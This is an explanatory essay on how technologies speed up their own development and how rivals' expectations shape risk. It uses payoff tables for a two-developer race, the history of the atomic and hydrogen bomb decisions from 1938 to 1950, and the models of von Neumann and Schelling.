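# Technology that speeds up technology, and why each party's risks depend on what others do

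## What the claim says and the concepts it uses

Autocatalytic development is technological change in which existing technologies help to produce new ones, so the stock of technology affects its own growth. Strategic interdependence means that each party's best choice, and the risk it faces, depend on what the others choose. Arguments about dangerous technologies, from the atomic bomb to artificial intelligence (AI), often combine the two ideas. The combined claim is roughly that modern technologies combine and speed one another up, and that this makes the risk any one developer runs, and the risk it is willing to run, depend on what it expects other developers to do.

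The words "this makes" connect two ideas that can each hold without the other. A single world laboratory with no rivals could use its tools to build better tools for centuries, and nobody would have to guess at anyone else's plans. Interdependence is much older than modern technology and doesn't require technology that improves itself. The entry *Game Theory* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens with an example from the Battle of Delium, which comes up in two of Plato's dialogues. A soldier reasons that if his side is going to win, his own contribution will hardly matter, and if it is going to lose, he will die for nothing. Either way he does better to run. Every other soldier can reason the same way, and each knows it, so even brave soldiers may all run before the enemy has moved. (Reading Plato this way is probably anachronistic.)

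The combined claim needs separate evidence that technology speeds itself up and that there is a dangerous race, because evidence for one is little or no evidence for the other. It also needs a mechanism by which the acceleration affects the race.

### Autocatalysis in chemistry and in technology

A catalyst is a substance that speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. A reaction is autocatalytic when one of its products catalyzes it. Wilhelm Ostwald introduced the idea in 1890, after he observed a compound called gamma-valerolactone reacting with water. The reaction accelerated as it went along because it produces an acid, which speeds it up.

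In the simplest autocatalytic reaction, a molecule of A meets a molecule of B and turns into a second B. The rate is *k*[A][B], a constant times the amount of A that remains times the amount of B so far. The reaction needs some B to start. If there is only a little, the reaction starts slowly, speeds up until there is as much B as A, and then slows as A runs short, so a graph of B against time is S-shaped. The slowdown matters for the analogy with technology because autocatalysis implies a period of acceleration but does not imply that the acceleration lasts. Anyone who applies the term to technology needs to explain what corresponds to A.

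Writers on technology usually borrow the collective version of autocatalysis, in which each substance speeds up the production of some other substance and need not speed up its own. The set as a whole keeps itself going from a supply of simple ingredients, the "food set". Hordijk and Kauffman (2022), in *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution*, apply this to an economy, with raw materials as the food set. Hammers, conveyor belts and computers help people to make tables, cars and animated films. Production does not use up these tools, which are themselves products of the same economy.

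An existing technology can help create a new one as a part or as a tool. The economist W. Brian Arthur had parts in mind when he wrote in 2009 that technologies must come into being "as fresh combinations of what already exists", a line that *A New Classification of Technologies* (2017) quotes. A smartphone, for example, combines functions that once required a computer, a telephone and a television set. A tool, such as the computer an animator uses to make a film, does not become part of the product. Strictly, only tools are catalysts in the chemist's sense, but parts also help the stock of technologies grow, and the term "autocatalytic development" covers both.

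Hordijk and Kauffman simulated an economy that began with ten goods. New goods arose from random combinations of up to four existing ones, and every good had a small fixed chance of helping to produce any other. When each good helped produce between five and six others on average, about half of the runs ended with a self-sustaining set, which usually included nearly the whole network. Hordijk and Kauffman conclude that their results "strongly support" the view of the economy as an autocatalytic set. That seems too strong, because they assigned the helping relations at random. The simulation makes it plausible that such sets form easily once each good helps produce enough others, but it doesn't show how many others a good helps produce in a real economy.

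In *Technology networks*, Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues (2017) looked for autocatalytic sets in patent filings from 1980 to 2011, covering more than 3,000 regions in 39 countries. They drew an arrow from one field of technology to another wherever patenting in the first preceded patenting in the second, in the same region, more often than chance would predict. A loop of arrows indicates an autocatalytic set. In their simple model, a one-way arrow yields steady growth and a loop yields exponential growth. They found that the patent record is "compatible with" a growing autocatalytic structure, and that fields at its core tended to appear in more patents. The cautious wording is right, because the order of patenting is not enough to show that one field helped another. A region with a good university may take up lasers first and telecommunications later without the lasers having helped.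 A loop also doesn't establish whether growth speeds up or merely continues, and economists' growth equations differ on this point.

### Risk from nature and risk from other people

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a story to show what changes when a risk depends on what other people do. A traveller has to cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, rocks sometimes fall on another, and cobras live on the third. By watching for a while, the traveller can estimate the danger at 10% for the rocks and 20% for the cobras. The traveller's choice doesn't affect how often rocks fall, so if the safe bridge is a day's hard walk upstream, the only question left is whether avoiding the 10% risk is worth the walk.

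Now suppose a pursuer with a gun is on the far bank, waiting at whichever bridge she expects the traveller to use. The safe bridge is safe only if she expects him elsewhere. He cannot estimate the probability of danger by watching the bridge, because the danger depends on her guess about his choice, and his choice depends on his guess about hers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* says that the question changes from "What can I do, given what is likely to happen?", which suits a choice against nature, to what to do in response to the choice of someone who is also reasoning and has beliefs about yours.

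Developers of a dangerous technology face both kinds of risk. Engineers can study whether a given design will fail, which doesn't depend on what rivals decide. But developers must also guess how many rivals will skip their tests, and how soon, while those rivals are making the same guess about everyone else.

The analogy is imperfect because the pursuer wants the traveller dead, whereas rival developers would mostly prefer that no disaster happened. That makes them more like the soldiers at Delium, especially when they face a shared risk, which harms every party regardless of who caused it. A private risk harms only the party that took it, like a fire that burns down a careless firm's own factory.

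### A worked example with two developers

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two developers are in a technology race, a contest in which parties gain by reaching a capability before their rivals. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, to be careful or fast. Being fast means deploying the technology before enough testing has identified safe ways to use it. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes this worry about AI in statecraft.

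The prize is worth 100. The developers split it 50–50 if they go at the same speed; otherwise the faster one gets 80 and the slower one 20. Each fast developer has some chance, independent of the other's, of causing a disaster, which would make the prize worthless. The table gives one developer's average payoff.

| Chance of disaster per fast developer, and split | Both careful | Fast against a careful rival | Careful against a fast rival | Both fast |
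|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 80–20 | 50 | 72 | 18 | 40.5 |
| 40%, 80–20 | 50 | 48 | 12 | 18 |
| 40%, 90–10 | 50 | 54 | 6 | 18 |

In the 10% row, a developer that goes fast against a careful rival gets 80 with probability 0.9, which averages 72. The careful rival gets 20 with the same probability, which averages 18. If both go fast, each gets 50 only if both are lucky, which averages 50 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 40.5. Going fast is therefore the better choice whether the rival is careful (72 against 50) or fast (40.5 against 18). So both developers go fast and average 40.5, though each would have preferred the 50 it would get if both were careful.

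That is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party does better by taking the risk whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint. According to the entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1997), the game is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who tried it out on two colleagues at the Rand Corporation in 1950. The name comes from a later story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone, and in this game the only equilibrium is for both to go fast. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. Flood and Dresher seem to have been interested in the dilemma because they thought it counted against treating equilibria as the natural solutions of games.

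The rival's choice affects a developer's risk here as well as its payoff. A careful developer faces no danger if its rival is also careful, but a 10% risk it cannot reduce if its rival is fast. If it then speeds up too, the total risk rises to 19%, an increase of nine points, compared with ten if the rival were careful. If each fast developer creates a 40% risk instead, speeding up adds 40 points when the rival is careful but only 24 when the rival is fast.

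The 40% case, in the middle row, is a different game. Being careful is now better against a careful rival (50 versus 48), while being fast is still better against a fast one (18 versus 12), so there are two equilibria, one where both parties are careful and one where both are fast. This is a coordination problem, in which each party prefers to do what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call it the stag hunt, after a fable that goes back to Rousseau in which two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can desert the other and catch a hare alone.

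Suppose a developer thinks its rival will be careful with probability *q*. Being careful then brings 50*q* + 12(1 − *q*) on average, and being fast brings 48*q* + 18(1 − *q*). Compared with being fast, being careful gains 2 if the rival is careful and loses 6 if the rival is fast, so it is the better choice only if 2*q* is at least 6(1 − *q*), which means *q* must be at least 75%. A developer that has no idea what its rival will do, and so puts the odds at fifty-fifty, should go fast (33 against 31). Both developers would be far better off if both were careful, and both may know this, but they may still race because neither is 75% sure that the other will be careful.

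In the last row, the faster side takes 90 instead of 80, and the danger is still 40%. Against a careful rival, going fast now brings 54, compared with 50 for being careful. Against a fast rival, going fast brings 18, compared with 6 for being careful. The larger reward for being ahead has brought back the prisoner's dilemma, even though the technology is no safer.

With an 80–20 split, going fast is the better choice against a careful rival if the danger is below 37.5%, and against a fast rival if it is below 60%. Between those two figures the developers have a coordination problem, and above 60% being careful is better whatever the rival does. Enough danger therefore makes developers careful, but it can take a lot. At 37% per developer, both still go fast, and the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is about 60%.

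The example is harsh in one respect, because the developers lose only the prize in a disaster. If, at the 10% danger, a disaster also did each of them further harm, measured in the same units, the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma until that harm reached 220, more than twice the value of the whole prize. Above 250, being careful would be the better choice in every case. Which game the developers are in can therefore depend on how bad each thinks a disaster would be. Race models published since 2013 are more detailed, but much of what they vary is the size of the danger and the reward for being ahead, which this example already includes.

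The outcome can also depend on whether one developer sees the other's choice before making its own. In the 40% game with the 80–20 split, a developer that sees the first one's choice will match it. The first can therefore expect 50 from being careful and 18 from being fast, so it chooses to be careful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about the stag hunt, where rational players who move in turn should have no difficulty reaching the better outcome. Seeing the first move does not help in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because the second player goes fast whatever the first does.

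### Four links between acceleration and interdependence

The example holds whether or not technology speeds itself up. Autocatalytic development might change the example's numbers, or what the developers can see, in four ways.

- A lead may compound, because the developer that is ahead can use its own technology to get further ahead, which is one way for an 80–20 split to become 90–10.
- Advances spill over to others through publication, imitation, staff moves or purchase, which puts a dangerous capability into more hands but also shrinks the reward for being first (with a 60–40 split and a 40% danger, care would pay whatever the rival did).
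- Separate inventions combine into new dangers that no single developer tested for, and CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report on military technology from a Washington think tank, treats accidents and "emergent effects" as the reasonable expectation when complex, novel and interactive technologies arrive.
- There is less time to see and answer what rivals do, so each developer has to act more on what it expects of them and less on what it has observed.

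## The atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1938 to 1950

In December 1938 scientists in Germany, Sweden and Denmark discovered that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, can split a nucleus of uranium. In August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, and in January 1950 President Truman decided to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Those who argued for building each bomb pointed to what a rival might be doing. Historians can now compare those fears with what the rivals were doing, in some detail for Germany and more roughly for the Soviet Union.

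### From fission to the factory

The atomic bomb depended on a series of discoveries rather than a single secret. Most of those listed in Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) supplied something that a later one needed. In 1934 Frédéric Joliot and Irène Curie in Paris made atoms artificially radioactive, and Enrico Fermi in Italy did the same with neutrons. Bombarding uranium with neutrons then led to the discovery of fission. It takes one neutron to split a nucleus, so if the split releases more than one, the reaction can keep itself going. (This is the autocatalytic reaction of the previous section, with uranium as A and neutrons as B.) In March 1939, groups in New York and Paris showed that fission does release neutrons.

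By early 1940 physicists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union had worked out that a reactor should be able to sustain a controlled chain reaction, given the right material to slow the neutrons. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon would work. Louis Turner at Princeton predicted that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. This element, later named plutonium, was used in the Nagasaki bomb. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, concluded that a factory could separate enough of uranium's rare light form, uranium-235, to make a bomb, as was later done for the Hiroshima bomb.

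This is autocatalytic development in one small field, and it affected the race fairly directly. Because the early results were published in journals, groups in four countries could reach the idea of a reactor within about nine months of one another. Anyone who had just seen the next step had reason to think that a German physicist had seen it too. But published results were not enough to get from the laboratory to the factory. That step was slow and very expensive, and during the war only the United States completed it, with British help.

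### Szilard's plan for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. His British colleagues found secrecy alien and thought a chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind. He tried again in January 1939 at Columbia University in New York, where Fermi answered "Nuts!" According to Szilard's recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi thought caution meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would work and taking precautions.

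On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing and he would cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning that he was working on fission but saying nothing about secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia group sent its own papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still disliked secrecy, but he accepted the majority's decision and asked the journal to hold the papers back. At the end of the month Szilard and Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that the date would establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, manuscripts would go to cooperating laboratories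 in America, England, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists promised their support, a group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that the plan would work.

Joliot cabled back that his opinion was "to publish now". Henry Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, puts his refusal down to one published letter. Weart, who had access to Joliot's papers and the recollections of a colleague, found a longer list of reasons:

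- Joliot believed in open science on principle.
- His group thought that a bomb was many years off, if anyone could build one at all, while nuclear power seemed much closer, and they would struggle to raise money for it if others got the credit.
- They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to a pact without precedent, which seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group.
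- An inaccurate press report had led them to think that Americans had already published the main result.
- Copies going around four countries would probably reach Germany anyway.

Szilard's scheme sensibly protected priority. This reduced the reward for publishing first, one of the things that makes restraint easier in the two-developer example. But each laboratory also had to believe that the others would hold back, and the French didn't believe it. It's unclear whether more trust would have been enough. If the French thought the danger was remote, publishing was the better choice for them whatever anyone else did, just as going fast is in the 10% row of that example. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them about it.

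On 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Weart credits this paper with setting off official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. Within days or weeks, physicists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office.

A year later physicists in America did censor themselves. Szilard persuaded Turner to hold back his plutonium paper, and Fermi, under pressure from a senior colleague, kept the carbon measurement secret. In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors and arranged for a committee of physicists to see every fission paper before it appeared. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. But by June German troops were overrunning France, so the danger looked much larger. The plan was also easier to carry out because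 it depended only on American editors and not on anyone in Paris.

Historians disagree about how much the secrecy achieved. Weart suggests that the carbon result might have changed the course of the war, because German scientists measured carbon wrongly in 1940 and gave up on it. Walker rejects this in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990), arguing that another German physicist caught the mistake and told the army, which chose heavy water because carbon of the required purity seemed too expensive. Walker's account is more persuasive because it rests on what the decision-makers knew at the time.

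### Arguing from what Germany might do

Szilard then helped bring about the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939. The letter is milder than its reputation. Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, called powerful new bombs "conceivable – though much less certain" than a chain reaction. He suggested that the government keep in touch with the physicists, perhaps through a trusted person acting unofficially. That person could also press for a supply of uranium ore and help find funds. The evidence about Germany, at the end of the letter, is thin. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments.

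Roosevelt saw the letter in October. The committee he set up did very little, and as late as April 1940 it left even secrecy to the physicists. Fear of a rival was not enough to start a large programme while a bomb still looked like a remote possibility.

The memorandum that Frisch and Peierls wrote in March 1940 made a stronger case, because they thought that they knew how to make a bomb. On Germany, Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, reasoned as follows. All the theoretical data were in print, so Germany might well be working on the weapon. This would be hard to find out, because a separation plant need not be large enough to attract attention. No shelter would protect people against such a bomb, and the best reply would be a threat to use a similar one. Separating the uranium would take several months at best, so it would be too late to start once Germany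 was known to have a bomb. Britain should therefore start at once, even if it never meant to attack with the weapon. (They thought that it might be unsuitable for Britain to use, because it would kill so many civilians.)

The argument works even if a German bomb is unlikely, as long as one is possible and hard to detect and a late start would be disastrous. Frisch and Peierls acknowledged that perhaps nobody in Germany had had the idea, and gave this as a reason to keep the memorandum secret. A German physicist could have written almost the same memorandum about Britain, and each side would then have been building a bomb because the other might be. The economist Thomas Schelling later analysed mutual fear of this kind.

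### The German programme and what the Allies knew

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1940. The German army began organising fission research in autumn 1939. According to Walker, its scientists had established by the end of 1941 that a reactor was feasible, at almost the same time as the Americans and the British. A 150-page report then urged the army to move to industrial scale. Army Ordnance, the weapons office, refused and never reconsidered. Germany was short of materials and had more urgent uses for them. Until 1942 its leaders also expected the war to end soon, so they were not interested in a weapon that was years away.

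The Americans made the opposite decision at about the same time. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about their work and based the warning on his own project's progress. The warning also helped his case for more resources. German scientists did know roughly the same physics, but Compton was wrong about what the German army would do with that knowledge.

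The Germans misjudged their rivals too. They thought it very unlikely that anyone else would build a bomb during the war. Bernstein and Cassidy (1995), in *Bomb Apologetics*, describe ten German physicists, whom the British were holding in a country house called Farm Hall, hearing the news of Hiroshima. Until that moment they had believed themselves far ahead. So expectations shaped both decisions, and both sets of expectations were wrong. (Formal models of races, which later writers developed, ask what such misjudgements do to the level of risk.)

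Some of the physicists at Farm Hall soon claimed that they had deliberately kept the bomb from Hitler. FAS (1994), a publication of the Federation of American Scientists, repeats a version of this claim, crediting German scientists with a quiet agreement to play down the possibility of a bomb. Walker finds no support for deliberate obstruction in the documents. He also asks why the scientists would have tried to prevent something they knew could not happen before the war ended.

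The Allies learned only gradually that Germany was not close to building a bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress, because its leading scientists were easy to locate and nobody could find signs of industrial plant. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, replied in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely but that he could not accept this as final while any contrary evidence remained unexplained. In February Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with Germany. By June he was speaking of the race in the past tense to some of them.

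Better evidence came from Alsos, an intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe. According to HistoryNet, when the mission reached Strasbourg in November 1944, its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers that included correspondence with Werner Heisenberg, Germany's best-known nuclear physicist. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time, but he was not quite certain until the Allies captured the remaining scientists and equipment in spring 1945.

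Groves's position was defensible in early 1944, but almost no evidence could have met his standard, because failing to find a factory never quite proves that there isn't one. The Americans also had evidence from the size of their own project. The bigger it turned out to be, the less likely it was that Germany could run a similar one under bombing, or hide it. Frisch and Peierls had assumed that separation would take months and that the cost was "not prohibitive", and both estimates were far too optimistic. Accurate estimates would have weakened both their case for fearing Germany and their case that Britain could build the bomb.

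### Why the work went on

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. He had joined to deter Germany from using a bomb of its own. In *Rotblat Account*, he says that he came to see the fear of a German bomb as groundless because the work was taking even the Americans so long. When he heard late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

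Rotblat also says that Groves remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though Rotblat was not sure of the exact words. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, finds the remark plausible but a little too perfect. He also reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British partly pushed Rotblat out to simplify a diplomatic quarrel over foreign scientists. The historian Stan Norris notes in a comment on the article that Rotblat stayed for eight months after the dinner. The news about Germany therefore probably mattered more to his decision to leave than Groves's remark did.

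Rotblat later asked why others had stayed. They most often cited scientific curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Most, he says, were content to let others decide how their work was used. He was recalling, decades later, people he disagreed with, so his account is weak evidence of how common each motive was. It does fit the fact that no other scientist left Los Alamos for the reasons he did.

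Fear of Germany explains the project's start much better than its continuation. Japan had no comparable programme, and using the bomb against it had nothing to do with deterring a nuclear rival. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind as the target.

Expectations about the Soviet Union may have partly taken over Germany's role, at least for Groves. Bohr foresaw a nuclear arms race with the Soviets, and in 1944 he urged Churchill to approach them about controlling the weapon before it was built. Churchill angrily rejected the idea, and that September he and Roosevelt signed a note turning it down, according to CERN Courier.

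### The chance of igniting the atmosphere

The bomb project also carried a possible risk to everyone on Earth. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion might start a reaction in the air's nitrogen that would spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the design work, still took the question seriously enough to travel to Michigan and discuss it with Compton. In a Los Alamos report finished in 1946, a year after the first test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found that heated air would lose energy by radiation faster than the reaction could supply it, but they still described further work as highly desirable.

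It is less clear what chance anyone regarded as acceptable. Compton wrote in his 1956 memoir that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him, reported that he had set a limit of about three chances in a million and that the calculated figure had come out slightly lower. Bethe objected in 1976 that nobody had calculated such a probability, because the physics made the event impossible. The number may therefore be Buck's misunderstanding or something Compton said loosely years later, and it should not be treated as a safety standard that the project applied.

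Taken at face value, a three-in-a-million risk is not negligible, since with about 2.3 billion people alive it meant roughly 7,000 deaths on average. The risk differs from the one in the two-developer example, where each fast developer has a separate chance of causing a disaster. If an atomic explosion could ignite the air, the first one would do it, whoever set it off. An American refusal to test would have prevented this disaster only if Germany and everyone else had also refused. Someone sure that a rival would test could conclude that their own test added no risk. Compton's stated view runs against that reasoning, since he said he would rather lose to the Nazis than take the chance.

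### The hydrogen bomb decision

A hydrogen bomb uses the earlier weapon, a fission bomb, to start a fusion reaction, in which light nuclei join together. Reactors built for the fission bomb programme can also make one of the materials it needs. By 1949 the idea of a hydrogen bomb was about seven years old, but work on it had never had high priority. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Within weeks some scientists and politicians were pressing for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, with Teller as the leading advocate. There had been no technical breakthrough, so the Soviet test best explains the sudden urgency. The idea that made the weapon practical came only after Truman decided to pursue it.

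The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to give the hydrogen bomb high priority. The General Advisory Committee (1949) met on 29 and 30 October, and none of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority programme. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They also pointed out that the bomb's power had no inherent limit, and that nobody could establish whether a design worked without building and exploding it. This meant that a government could not research the weapon quietly and decide later whether to build it.

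The members disagreed about what kind of promise to make. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the bomb, because its dangers to humanity outweighed any military advantage and they hoped to set an example. They argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviets ever used such a weapon, the United States could do comparable damage in return with its large stock of atomic bombs.

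Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the weapon in even stronger terms, as "necessarily an evil thing", but proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. This is close to a conditional commitment, a promise of restraint that holds only while rivals meet a stated condition. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country developing the weapon would have to test it, and existing instruments would very probably detect the test. The need for a full-scale test was also what made the weapon so hard to explore cautiously.

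Supporters of the hydrogen bomb said that the Soviets would get it sooner or later, and that forgoing it would make the United States a second-class power at best and amount to surrender at worst. The chemist Harold Urey was unhappy about his conclusion but said, "I do not think we should intentionally lose the armaments race" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2011). The same article says that Truman sided with Teller because he could not be sure of Stalin's restraint and had good reason to doubt it. A Soviet-backed coup had brought Czechoslovakia under Moscow's control in 1948, and the communists had won in China in 1949.

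The two sides disagreed mainly about how dangerous it would be to fall behind for a while, and less about what the Soviets would do. The committee's majority accepted that the Soviets might go ahead, and thought the United States could withstand it. In the two-developer example, this means that a careful developer with a fast rival still does tolerably well. If the majority was right, the country could hold back without trusting Stalin at all, but if Urey was right, it needed to be very confident that Stalin would hold back too. Nobody tried to find out whether such confidence was justified. An essay in The New York Review of Books notes that neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative, and argues that they may have missed a great opportunity for arms control.

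In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, tried to estimate what the United States would have lost by waiting. He imagined that it had followed the committee's advice, which included faster work on improved fission bombs. He assumed that the Soviets would ignore this restraint and test a large bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion, as they did in August 1953. The Americans would have detected the test at once and could have started their own programme then.

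In reality, the United States tested its first full hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviets tested theirs in 1955. In the worst case York thought plausible, the Soviet test would still have come in 1955. He thought a delay until 1957 or 1958, well after the first American test, was more likely, because Soviet scientists would have lacked the stimulus and information that American tests gave them. On this account, the American programme sped up the Soviet programme it was meant to counter. York judged that the committee had been basically correct.

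York had no access to Soviet archives, so he had to infer how much Soviet scientists gained from American tests, and his later dates depend on that inference. His worst case doesn't, and it is the stronger part of his argument, because the Americans would still have had roughly two years' warning and a large and improving stock of fission bombs. Truman could not have known those dates in January 1950, but he did have the committee's argument that the existing stockpile made it safe to wait. That argument would have applied even if Stalin had been determined to build a hydrogen bomb. Waiting would have been much riskier for a country without such a stockpile.

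## Theories of mutual fear and a secret weapons programme, 1955 to 1992

A computer created by the mathematician John von Neumann played a key role in building the hydrogen bomb and also improved scientists' understanding of the weather. Von Neumann was a founder of game theory and, by 1955, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission. In *Can we survive technology?*, an essay for *Fortune* magazine that June, von Neumann (1955) argued that nobody can separate dangerous techniques from useful ones, and that technical progress was becoming too big for the Earth.

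### Von Neumann's finite Earth

Von Neumann describes how the industrial revolution brought more energy, better control of processes and faster communication, each of which made the other two more effective, an example of collective autocatalysis. He argues that human reaction times and habits fix how long most large undertakings take, so faster technology mostly let people do larger things in the same time. Businesses and states grew to match, and until the early twentieth century they had room to grow. He thought this room had been a safety factor because it absorbed the tensions that new technology created.

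By 1955 John von Neumann thought technology was running out of room to expand. He expected existing nations soon to be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. He thought even a minor invention in nuclear weapons might prove decisive before the other side could devise an answer. His main example of a future technology was climate control. A thin layer of dark material spread on polar ice could melt it, at about the cost of developing a railway system. That might change the weather in countries that had never agreed to it.

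He gave several reasons why banning the dangerous techniques would not work. The sciences are so intertwined that stopping one branch for good would mean stopping them all. Useful and harmful techniques are also so close together that it is never possible "to separate the lions from the lambs". As evidence, he cited military officials' efforts to keep classified science apart from open science. They had worked hard at this, but each success lasted perhaps five years, and a ban would have to last indefinitely. Governments would also gain by breaking a ban, since the harmful techniques have military uses. Somebody would therefore have to enforce the ban worldwide, and an authority capable of that could exist only if nations had already settled their differences. Finally, he thought that prohibiting invention went against the spirit of the industrial age.

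The argument about incentives matters most to the combined claim because it connects entangled technology to rivalry. If a harmful technique is closely related to one that everybody wants, cheating is easy, and each government has reason to expect that others will cheat. This argument doesn't depend on von Neumann's forecasts, some of which were poor (he thought that energy might be free within a few decades). But he says little about an easier kind of ban, which forbids a use of a technique but not the technique itself, as the 1972 biological weapons treaty did.

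He would have preferred to abolish war, but doubted that memories of the last one would restrain anyone for long, so he recommended only "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" and new political arrangements that nobody could design in advance. This offers little guidance, because a government can hardly tell which small decision is correct without some idea of what its rival is about to do, and the rival is in the same position.

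### Schelling's model of reciprocal fear

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and shoot first. The householder can see this, so he has a reason to shoot before the burglar does, and the burglar can see that too. Schelling wanted to know whether two rational parties could reason themselves into a fight like this, starting from a temptation to strike first that was too small to cause one by itself.

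He assumed that peace is worth 1 to each of two countries. A country that attacks by surprise gets 0.5 and its victim loses 0.5. If both attack at once, each gets 0. Even a successful surprise attack is therefore worse for the attacker than peace, so two countries that trusted each other completely would never fight.

Now suppose the other country might attack even though it shouldn't. Its leader may be irrational, the country may want war more than anyone realises, or someone may make a mistake. If the chance of such an attack is 20%, holding back has a payoff of 1 with probability 0.8 and −0.5 with probability 0.2, which averages 0.7. Attacking first has a payoff of 0.5 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.4.

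| Chance that the other country attacks | Payoff from holding back | Payoff from attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | −0.20 | 0.10 |

Each extra ten points of danger takes 0.1 off the advantage of holding back, and at 50% the advantage is gone. (Schelling's own figures also allow for the chance that a country attacks by mistake after deciding not to. That changes the payoff from holding back but leaves the tipping point at 50%.)

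The tipping point depends on the value of surprise. If a surprise attack gains the attacker 0.9 and the victim loses 0.9, a 10% danger of being attacked is enough to justify striking first. A new weapon that makes striking first more effective can therefore turn a tolerable suspicion into a reason for war, even though nobody's intentions have changed. This is one way technical progress can make each side's risk depend more on the other.

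It is less clear that fear of the other side's fear adds to the danger. If each country puts the danger at 20%, and each knows this, both can work out that the other does better to hold back, so neither has anything to fear beyond the original 20%. If one country's chance of attacking is 80%, the steadier country will attack to protect itself, and the erratic one, foreseeing this, will attack too. Schelling therefore found that between rational parties who know the risks, either the danger stays where it started or war becomes certain, with no gradual build-up.

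That result depends on Schelling's generous assumption that when the danger is 20%, and the game is therefore a coordination problem, both sides will recognise the outcome they both prefer and choose it. He admits that this is questionable when surprise is worth nearly as much as peace. In the two-developer example, parties who could not count on such an understanding ended up racing.

A gradual spiral does appear if danger makes each side more likely to attack by accident. Nervousness could cause this, since a householder frightened by a burglar is more likely to fire, and his fright also frightens the burglar. Schelling's more interesting case does not depend on nervousness. A warning system can mistake seagulls for bombers or fail to recognise real bombers, and guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A government that becomes more worried will sensibly tell its staff to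 act on weaker evidence. This raises the chance of a false alarm, which puts the other country in more danger, so that country adjusts its own system in the same way.

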